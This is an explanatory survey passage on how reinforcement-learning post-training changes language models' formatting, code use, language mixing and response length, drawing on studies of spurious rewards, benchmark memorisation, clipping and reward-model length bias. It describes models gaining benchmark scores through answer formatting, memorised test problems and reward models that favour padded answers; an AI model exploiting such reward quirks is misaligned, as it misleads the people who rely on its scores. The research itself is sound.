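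So far, the base model has usually given an answer, but in a place the extractor didn't check. It is less clear how to count a gain when the base model gives no answer. On the ticket question, for example, it might calculate that 6 × 7 = 42, then start another problem without ever giving the cost of the tickets. If the trained model gives "42 dollars" and stops, it may have improved, or its output may only have become easier to read.

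A pilot for *Same Answer, New Box* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one model trained from it on 500 MMLU questions, with an instruction that differed from those in the main study. The trained model's gain was 18.0 points with the box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor, so formatting accounted for just 31% of the larger gain.

| | Base | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives an answer that the fixed extractor can read | 54.8% | 75.8% |
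| Correct among those | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| Correct overall | 30.6% | 43.0% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. If the trained model had answered as often as it did but with the base model's 55.8% accuracy, it would have scored 42.3% overall, so answering more often accounts for 11.7 of the 12.4 points. The definition of format gain excludes these points because the fixed extractor counts a missing answer as wrong.

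That seems the right choice for judging how useful a model is, because someone who asks for the price of six tickets needs an answer, as does any software that depends on the response. The extra answers don't look like guesses. The trained model gave readable answers to 21.0% more of the questions and correct answers to 12.4% more, a ratio of 59%, whereas random guessing among four options would give 25%.

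But the trained model does not necessarily know more about the subjects in MMLU. The base model may have been able to choose the same options if something had made it finish. The pilot did not test this, but one way to do so is to compare the probabilities that the base model gives to the four letters. This method requires no written answer, and a widely used evaluation program scores MMLU this way by default. If the base model did as well as the trained one on the questions it had left unanswered, training would have taught it to finish its responses rather than to solve more problems.

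The fixed extractor also can't distinguish a missing answer from one in an unfamiliar form. In another pilot, a Llama-3.1-8B model appeared to lose 19 points after training. On ARC-Challenge, the extractor extracted an answer from 90% of the base model's responses but only 68% of the trained model's, and on MMLU the figure fell from 70% to 38%. Where it could extract an answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model, at 75.5% against 73.8%. In the main study, language models checked a sample of the responses in which the extractor had found no answer, and they found one in about 70% of them.

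Reporting the share of readable answers alongside overall accuracy would expose both problems. Accuracy among readable answers is less reliable by itself, because a model can raise it by leaving hard questions unanswered.

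## How writing habits spread without being rewarded

Boxes and tags spread because a reward or an extractor depends on them. Other habits, such as using bullet lists, writing Python code or mixing two languages, can spread even if they don't affect the checker's score. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

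### The covariance rule

Give each response a score s for the habit, say 1 if it contains a bullet list and 0 if it doesn't. The habit's level T is the average of s over the model's responses. A training step multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω:

ω = probability after the step / probability before the step

Let E stand for the average over responses from the model before the step. The habit's level was E[s] and is now E[ω × s]. Probabilities still add up to 1 after the step, so E[ω] = 1, and therefore:

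ΔT = E[ω × s] − E[s] = E[ω × s] − E[ω] × E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A habit grows if the responses that show it gain more probability than the average response, for whatever reason. The change in the habit's level equals the covariance between the habit and the factor by which training changes each response's probability.

Suppose that 40 of 100 responses use bullet lists. Of those 40, 30 are correct, and 30 of the other 60 are also correct. One training step multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.10 and of each wrong response by 0.85.

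| Responses | Before | Factor | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, with list | 30 | 1.10 | 33.0 |
| Wrong, with list | 10 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Correct, no list | 30 | 1.10 | 33.0 |
| Wrong, no list | 30 | 0.85 | 25.5 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, and lists rise from 40% to 41.5%. The covariance gives the same answer, 0.415 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.015. When the factor depends only on correctness, as it does here, the rule simplifies to:

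ΔT = g × f × (1 − f) × d

Here g is the gap between the two factors (0.25), f is the share of responses with the habit (0.4), and d is how much more accurate those responses are than the rest (75% − 50% = 0.25). Egashira and colleagues used conditional advantage to measure the same kind of association for keywords. In their runs the checker rewarded the keyword, whereas in this example the habit grows only because it is associated with correct answers.

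If the same factors kept applying, the wrong responses would disappear and lists would level off at 50%, their share of the correct responses. In a real model, the share of lists can rise above 50%, because an update that makes a list more likely on one question usually makes lists more likely on others too. The covariance rule still holds, but researchers then have to measure ω instead of calculating it from the rewards.

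The probabilities of all the responses to any one question add up to 1, so ω averages 1 for each question separately. Under the rule, lists therefore gain nothing from being common on easy questions and spread only if they go along with better answers to the same question.

### Following hints that are sometimes right

Soubki and colleagues first simulated 512 questions with 16 possible responses each. A hidden quality score determined how often each response earned a reward. Some responses also carried a label that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The label became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

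They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in the prompt such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no hints. To measure the habit, they gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and recorded how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it.

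Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, the effect of the hint was close to zero at the end of training, which makes sense because a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random pick among four options. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over 100 updates came within 0.033 of the measured change.

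Hint-following contributes more to correct answers than the label in the simulation does. Copying a hint that is right 75% of the time helps a model get answers right, at least if its own arithmetic is less accurate than that. The paper's definition of hitchhiking covers both cases, because it requires only that the reward function doesn't explicitly target the trait.

The rule also worked for features inside a model. For 15 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base trained on GSM8K, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The full Price equation has a second term for cases where the same text gets a different score after the update, but Soubki and colleagues removed it here by training only the layers above the one they measured. Features that were positively correlated with the reward at the start generally grew but levelled off after about three to five steps, while accuracy kept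 improving.

These close matches are less impressive than they look, because the rule is an identity. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the rule can explain a change only after it has happened. The experiments mainly show that a sample of responses is enough to estimate the covariance.

The covariance also doesn't show why the responses with lists gained probability. They may have been correct more often, or shorter, or more to a judge's taste. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) addresses this question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to identify and measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of an unwanted trait. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they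 checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

### Gains from coin tosses

The best-known case of a habit that spread without a reward comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the true reward with others that contain little or no information about correctness. One reward was assigned by coin toss, another went to any response with a non-empty box, and a third went to responses that matched a wrong answer, taken from cases where the model's most common answer was incorrect.

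| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Wrong answers | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The essay by Chandak and colleagues quotes an earlier version of the paper, which reported 16.4 points for the box reward. Other model families gained little. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true answers, and Llama models' scores mostly stayed the same or fell with the uninformative rewards.

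The coin-toss reward is the hardest to explain. It has a J of 0, so on average it carries no signal, and the model should only drift. Yet accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount across reward probabilities, even when each response had only a 0.1% chance of a reward. With 16 rollouts per question, only about 1.6% of groups would then contain any reward.

### The shift to code

Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program followed by the output 10.816653826391969, which is right to the last digit, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. All the rewards made this habit more common. With most of them, the share of responses containing code reached about 90% within 15 steps. The coin-toss reward took longer, but the share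 got as high as 95.6%.

The habit went with better answers in some models and worse ones in others:

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Effect of forcing code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

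The paper gives the first model's accuracy without code as 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another, but only 28.0% fits the model's overall score of 49.4%. To force the use of code, Shao and colleagues made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

The covariance rule predicts that, with true rewards, code use will spread in the first two models and decline in the last two. It did decline in the last two, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% of the average gain came from questions on which the model stopped using code. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code use spread quickly, then slowly declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. This also fits the rule, because the accuracy advantage of responses with code was shrinking.

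But the rule can't explain the effect of a coin-toss reward in this way, because a coin toss is uncorrelated with correctness. Correct responses don't become more likely on average, so habits can't spread by appearing in them. Something else must be making responses with code more likely.

The spread of code probably doesn't fully explain the accuracy gain, either. If code use rose from 65.0% to 95.6% and responses with and without code each stayed as accurate as before, accuracy would rise from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That 10-point increase is roughly half of the gain from coin-toss rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding only responses without the word "python". The box reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still gave the same gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder problems. They suggest that wrong labels are often close to the right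 answer, or that this reward works partly like a format reward, since a response must contain a readable answer to match any label.

### Does clipping favour common habits?

One explanation for the coin-toss result involves clipping, a rule in GRPO's loss. GRPO usually makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far they can move each token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a rollout with a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value before the updates.

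Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the upper limit is 0.06. For a token with a probability of 0.90, it would be 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping only limits how far the probability can fall, to 0.72. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes would otherwise cancel out, but clipping leaves a small net push towards whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which happens to help.

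To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. In one, they disabled it in the software. In the other two, they arranged the batches so that the model made only one update per set of rollouts, which leaves nothing to clip. With clipping, random rewards increased both code use and accuracy. Without it, the main runs showed no such rise over 650 steps, though repeat runs with other random seeds went up or down by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the paper's first version, but they present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

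Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping did make the model's output more predictable, as the explanation requires, but more predictable output wasn't reliably more accurate. When they trained the model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend.

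They also argue that clipping is too weak to matter, because it affected no more than 0.2% of tokens and, by their calculation, the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large. This argument isn't decisive, because under random rewards the rest of the signal is noise, which grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A consistent push in one direction grows in proportion to the number of updates, so a push 17 times smaller could catch up after about 17² ≈ 290 updates. The repeated training runs are stronger evidence, but their results conflict with those of Shao and colleagues. Both groups saw large differences between runs, so settling the matter would take many more runs.

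### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training text, collected from the web, included benchmark problems with solutions, and that training with spurious rewards makes the model more likely to retrieve those solutions. If so, the gains should disappear on questions that the model can't have seen.

The evidence for the first step is very good. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often they completed the rest word for word:

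| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model scored only 2.0%.

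Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, long expressions full of fractions and powers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains.

The new problems also differ from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers, such as 6490.42220471333. A model that writes code it can't run will rarely predict such an output correctly, and Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy collapse for this reason on their decimal sums. So random rewards could fail on the new problems even if the gains on MATH-500 came from the habit of writing code rather than from memory. New competition problems are a fairer test. On AIME 2025, the uninformative rewards changed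 accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, compared with about +10 on AIME 2024. That fits the memorisation account, although each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

Recall of answers alone doesn't explain all the results either. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when a familiar problem is given new numbers and therefore a new answer. When the story around the problem changes, the model stops using code. They suspect that it saw many worked solutions with code before reinforcement learning. If so, the code habit and the memorised problems may come from the same training text, and the two explanations overlap. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

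Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, sharply lowered the Qwen models' scores before reinforcement learning. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought it back to the score it reached without the template and with greedy decoding. This agrees with the higher baseline that Zeng and colleagues measured, and it means that part of the 21.4-point gain can be explained without new reasoning or memorised answers.

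### Stronger models and reachable behaviour

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help any model that is already strong on the training questions. Their argument counts how much credit the correct responses lose. Suppose n of G responses are correct. With a perfect checker, the correct responses together score n × (G − n) / G above the group average. The difference between this total and what they get from coin tosses is the damage:

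average damage = n × (G − n) / G

variance of the damage = n × (G − n) / (4 × G)

In a group of 16, the average damage is 4 if 8 responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The variance falls from 1 to 0.44. Strong models should therefore have less damage and steadier training curves.

The second conclusion holds up better than the first. The average damage exactly equals the total a perfect checker would have given, so coin tosses destroy the whole signal at every level of ability. A strong model loses less only because that total was smaller to begin with. This can explain why its accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

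The experiments also show gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama-3.1-8B model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. With clipping, it improved by a comparable amount, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. But Chen and colleagues say that this Llama's base and teacher models both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation could explain the gain. The starting score is also suspiciously low. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 89.1% for the same model with a much longer response limit, so some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the limit.

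*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) argues that random rewards help if the prompt already elicits useful behaviour from the starting model and some of the random updates happen to strengthen it. The paper calls the relevant property reachability, meaning how much performance further training can attain without feedback about correctness. In one experiment, two versions of a model trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In another, the researchers replaced the question with random tokens and trained a version of OLMo-2 with and without the instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed, so the instruction affected training even when there was no real question to recognise.

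This is compatible with both the code habit and memorised solutions, since either could be the behaviour the model can already produce. The dispute often mixes two separate questions: what becomes more common, and why it does so when the reward contains no information. Code, memory and familiarity with a layout are possible answers to the first question, and clipping and chance are possible answers to the second. The evidence is much better on the first. Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. But they see agreement that a model's existing tendencies can override the predictions based on J, and that benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

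### Drift between languages

If a checker looks only at the boxed answer, a response of 42 to the ticket question gets the same reward whether its working is in English, Chinese or a mixture. Mixing languages can still spread if the responses that do it are right more often. Suppose 10% of responses mix languages, and these are right 10 percentage points more often than the rest. With the factors from the bullet-list example, mixing would spread by 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.2 percentage points per step, which is enough to matter over hundreds of steps.

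Mixing can also spread if it has no effect on accuracy. The covariance is then zero on average, but each step uses a small sample of responses, and the few mixed ones may happen to be right or wrong. The amount of mixing therefore drifts randomly, as gene frequencies do in a small population, and a reward for correctness alone does not counter this drift.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for competing ways of expressing a solution. An expression becomes more common if its advantage is above the average and less common if below, so even a correct expression can become rarer. A method that works well on a few specialised problems can be displaced by brute computation that works more widely. The paper calls this expression pruning. By the same logic, a model could lose a language or a technical vocabulary that it uses correctly because another one earns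 rewards more often.

Models can change language quickly when they are rewarded for it. Qwen switched to Chinese when Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected English. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its chain of thought without any such reward. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to a base model trained mostly on English and Chinese text.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If 190 of 200 words are in that language, the reward is 0.95. DeepSeek also trained a 7B model with and without this reward. Language consistency declined steadily without the reward and remained stable with it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same but made programming results slightly worse. DeepSeek still used the reward because people find the reasoning easier to read in one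 language.

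## Why responses grow longer

Training's most visible effect is on response length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to check and correct its own work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the growth may come from the training loss instead. They found self-checking in base models before any reinforcement learning, including R1-Zero's. R1-Zero checked itself more often than its base model, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

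Extra length is verbosity unless it makes a right answer more likely. In one comparison in *ERR+* (2026), GRPO lengthened a model's answers to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU from 6,266 to 7,440 tokens, while accuracy went from 51.7% to 51.6%. On GPQA, it added about 650 tokens and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. The extra length on MMLU looks like verbosity, while on GPQA it could be a mixture of verbosity and useful length.

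Measuring the lengths of right and wrong responses separately tells us more, but wrong responses tend to be longer anyway. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) describes the reason as debated. Question difficulty is one possible reason, and it can produce misleading trends. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens on easy questions and 600 on hard ones, and half of its wrong answers are on easy questions, so its wrong answers average 400 tokens. If training teaches it to answer all the easy questions correctly, that average rises to 600, although its responses have not become longer on any question.

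### Dividing the loss by length

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, A, and divides the response's loss by its number of tokens, n. Each token is therefore weighted by A / n. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in a response of 100 tokens and 0.001 in a response of 1,000. A right answer with an advantage of +1 is reinforced by the same amounts, so short right answers get the strongest reinforcement per token.

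The pushes add up to the same total for both lengths, which looks fair. But the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the update that raises the average reward has to apply the full advantage to every token. If P is the probability of the whole response, and we leave out clipping, the two methods maximize:

standard policy gradient: average of A × log P

GRPO: average of (A / n) × log P

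GRPO's update uses a reward of A / n instead of A, where A is the response's advantage and n is its length in tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, it scores −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000, so a model that can't find the right answer does better by writing more.

Suppose that a model's responses to one question are equally divided between four kinds, and that one step changes the share of each kind by ten times its score:

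| Responses | Score | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.010 | 25% | 27.50% |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | 25% | 25.25% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.010 | 25% | 22.50% |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | 25% | 24.75% |

Right responses shrink from an average of 550 tokens to 531, and wrong ones grow from 550 to 571. The average over all responses stays at 550. If right and wrong responses start with the same mix of lengths, the two changes cancel at any level of accuracy, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

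So the division does not necessarily make a model write more overall, but it reliably reduces the penalty per token on long wrong responses. Suppose that half of the responses are right and 500 tokens long, 40% are wrong and also 500 tokens long, and 10% are wrong and ramble on for 5,000 tokens. A step of similar size then cuts the average length from 950 tokens to 942. If the rambling responses got the same penalty per token as the other wrong ones, the average would fall to 905. Because the division removes most of this pressure against rambling, other causes of growth can lengthen responses more easily.

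### Which responses grew

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers grew slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When the researchers trained the model only on its right answers, neither kind changed much in length.

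They blame giving every token equal credit, together with the scaling by length. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two choices from the effect of simply having wrong answers in training. The model with stable lengths was also much less accurate at the game (53.6%, compared with 71.4% under GRPO), so the two sets of wrong answers came from different questions.

The effect can be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 GRPO steps, the average length of correct answers to 100 GSM8K questions rose from 211.6 to 212.0 tokens, and that of incorrect answers rose from 281.2 to 295.3. The direction fits the theory, but the averages for incorrect answers are based on few questions.

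In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a better test by computing advantages from the whole group as usual, then leaving either the right or the wrong responses out of the update. In the four-row example above, the average length would fall to 540 tokens if only the right responses were used and rise to 560 if only the wrong ones were. Mu and colleagues likewise found that outputs became shorter after training on only the right responses and longer after training on only the wrong ones.

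A loss can favour length for a bad reason and still produce a model that makes some use of the extra length. In tests on a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, training on wrong responses alone gave an average of 46.1% on four benchmarks outside the training data. Training on right responses alone gave 44.1%, and training on both gave 44.9%.

The bias also depends on how much the responses to one question differ in length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared two small models under GRPO's averaging. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the standard deviation of response lengths for the same question was 110% of the mean. Its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, and training was unstable. For the DeepSeek-trained 1.5B model, the standard deviation was 45% of the mean, and training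 was stable.

### Two losses that treat tokens equally

Liu and colleagues correct the bias in a method called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It replaces n with a constant C, such as the maximum response length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation. DAPO, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DAPO*, keeps the standard deviation but divides by the number of tokens in the whole group. For G responses to one question, the three objectives are:

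GRPO: (1/G) × sum of (A / n) × log P

Dr. GRPO: (1/G) × sum of ((r − mean) / C) × log P

DAPO: (1/N) × sum of A × log P, where N is the total number of tokens in the group

In a group with one wrong response of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, both corrected losses penalize every token equally. DAPO still gives less weight per token to questions with long responses, because their N is larger, while Dr. GRPO uses the same C for every question.

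Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on competition mathematics. Responses grew in both runs while the reward was rising, which fits the idea that some extra length is useful. After the reward began rising more slowly, responses kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO, with similar accuracy. A larger model trained with Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. The two losses differ in both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Verma treats the division by the standard deviation as a separate bias.

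Yu and colleagues argue that, with GRPO's averaging, the model learns too little from good long solutions and is penalised too little for long stretches of gibberish and repetition. Adding token-level averaging to a partly improved recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, but they also report more stable training and healthier growth in response length. The full recipe reached 50%, compared with 30% for their plain GRPO run.

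PPO implementations can have the same problem as GRPO. The PPO formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined do, including Hugging Face's TRL. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because all sequences have the same length. Training that a paper describes as PPO may therefore have the same bias.

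### When the same division shortens responses

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, also divides by length, yet its responses can shrink. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, attribute this to clipping. GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token and clips tokens one by one. GSPO takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the response:

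s = (new P / old P)^(1/n)

If s moves too far from 1, the whole response drops out of the update. In the experiments, right responses dropped out when s rose above 1.0025, and wrong ones when it fell below 0.998. The lower limit is closer to 1, so wrong responses drop out sooner. Right responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones. Mu and colleagues created the same imbalance on purpose.

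Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by n, which cancels the division. The table shows the average length on validation questions and the accuracy on two competitions:

| Model and method | Tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
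| Qwen3-30B-A3B, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Response length and accuracy rose together, most noticeably for the larger model on AIME 2025. But the lengths are averages over correct and incorrect responses, so they don't show whether the correct ones, the incorrect ones or both got longer.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether length itself produced the gains. When they trained a 7B model that reads images as well as text, its responses collapsed in length under GSPO but grew under GRPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data stopped the collapse. GSPO averaged 43.6% over six benchmarks with or without the collapse, while LUSPO scored about 2 points higher when trained on either dataset. LUSPO's better weighting of tokens may have helped more than the extra length did.

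### Rewards and penalties for length

A reward can also change length directly. The format-and-length reward that Xin and colleagues tested explicitly favours longer responses, and a faulty checker can favour them by accident. By the covariance rule, a reward for correctness alone also favours length if longer responses to the same question are correct more often, and no correction to the loss should prevent this.

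Whether responses grow or shrink depends on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about audio recordings. With plain GRPO and a reward for the final answer, its responses shrank almost to nothing. With a reward for reasoning steps but no length penalty, they grew out of control. The full reward, which included the penalty, kept their length stable.

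Nohara and colleagues compared several penalties for length. The first two below change the reward:

RLOO-LP: reward = c × (1 − α × f)

ALP: reward = c − β × n × max(a, 1/G)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the model's accuracy on the question. In RLOO-LP, f rises from 0 to 1 as a response gets longer compared with other right answers to the question, and is 0.5 at their average length. Wrong answers get 0 whatever their length. ALP penalizes wrong answers for length too, but its penalty is much smaller on hard questions. With β = 0.00001 and groups of 16, a 10,000-token response loses 0.09 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time and about 0.006 on one it never solves.

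When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO can restore a mild length penalty to full strength because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It amplifies a small format bonus in the same way. *EFRame* (2025) warns that wrong answers then earn a positive advantage merely for being shorter, and its training uses only 1 and 0 as rewards where possible. Nohara and colleagues used DAPO's dynamic sampling to discard questions whose responses were all right or all wrong, since those groups carried no information about correctness.

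Mu and colleagues use the same effect deliberately, but only on easy questions. When all responses to a question are correct, they add a reward based on relative length, which makes the model more concise without lowering its overall performance. Limiting the length reward to these questions seems sensible, because the shorter responses are also correct. On a hard question, a response may be short and wrong because the model stopped reasoning too early.

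A different approach is to train on only the shortest responses. Nohara and colleagues tried this with a method called GFPO, keeping the 8 shortest of 16 responses to each question, but two models produced longer responses. The team suspects that the filter removed long wrong answers from the update, so the models received no penalty for them. Other researchers had reported shorter responses with GFPO, so the result may depend on the set-up.

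### Responses cut off at the token limit

Every training run has a maximum response length. A response that reaches it usually has no final answer, and by default it gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If the reasoning was sound and needed another 200 tokens, this is a false negative, like giving zero to a correct answer of 42 because it wasn't boxed. The error is systematic because it affects only long responses, and it teaches the model to avoid long reasoning even when it works.

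Yu and colleagues first tried masking, which leaves responses cut off at the length limit out of the loss. Training became more stable, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. But masking also removes the penalty from responses that would never have finished. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that most over-long responses are wrong or repeat themselves endlessly.

The second remedy is a penalty that starts before the limit. In DAPO, it is 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then grows in a straight line to −1 at the limit of 20,480:

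penalty = (16,384 − n) / 4,096

DAPO adds this to a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

| Length | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | 0 | −2 |

Even with the length penalty, a long right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong answer of any length. Unlike masking, the penalty also encourages the model to finish before it is cut off. However, it gives a right answer of 18,000 tokens a lower reward than one of 16,000. That difference is noise if the designer cares only about correctness, but intended if the designer also wants to save compute.

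Adding the gradual penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. This gain can't be compared directly with the gain from masking, because Yu and colleagues added their changes one after another and loosened the clipping between these two. The 3-point difference is also only about one AIME problem, although they averaged over 32 attempts at each. Both remedies probably work better than the default, but the evidence doesn't show which is better.

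For some models, a higher token limit would let few more responses finish. When Nohara and colleagues doubled the test-time limit for the DeepSeek-trained 1.5B model from about 32,000 tokens to 64,000, the share of cut-off responses hardly changed.

### Learned rewards and long answers

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues showed that reward models trained on human preferences tend to score long responses highly, and that language models trained against them become verbose. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues extended this finding to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025). In a collection of human votes on chatbot responses, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 39% of the preferred responses and 32% of the others.

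Better responses may need more words and more lists, so Zhang and colleagues also made pairs of responses that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. When examples favouring lists made up just 0.7% of the training data, a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Training a language model against biased reward models then made lists and bold text more common in its responses.

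The direction of the length bias has since become less predictable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K questions. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the concise and padded answers above the wrong one equally often.

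An older DeBERTa-based model picked the concise right answer no more often than chance but usually picked the padded right one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the old preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Training against one of these models could make responses too short. The test uses deliberate padding, so it can't show how the models rate answers that are long because the question is hard.

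People don't always prefer longer responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of human votes in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will fail on these cases. Length is only one of several simple features to check. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks.

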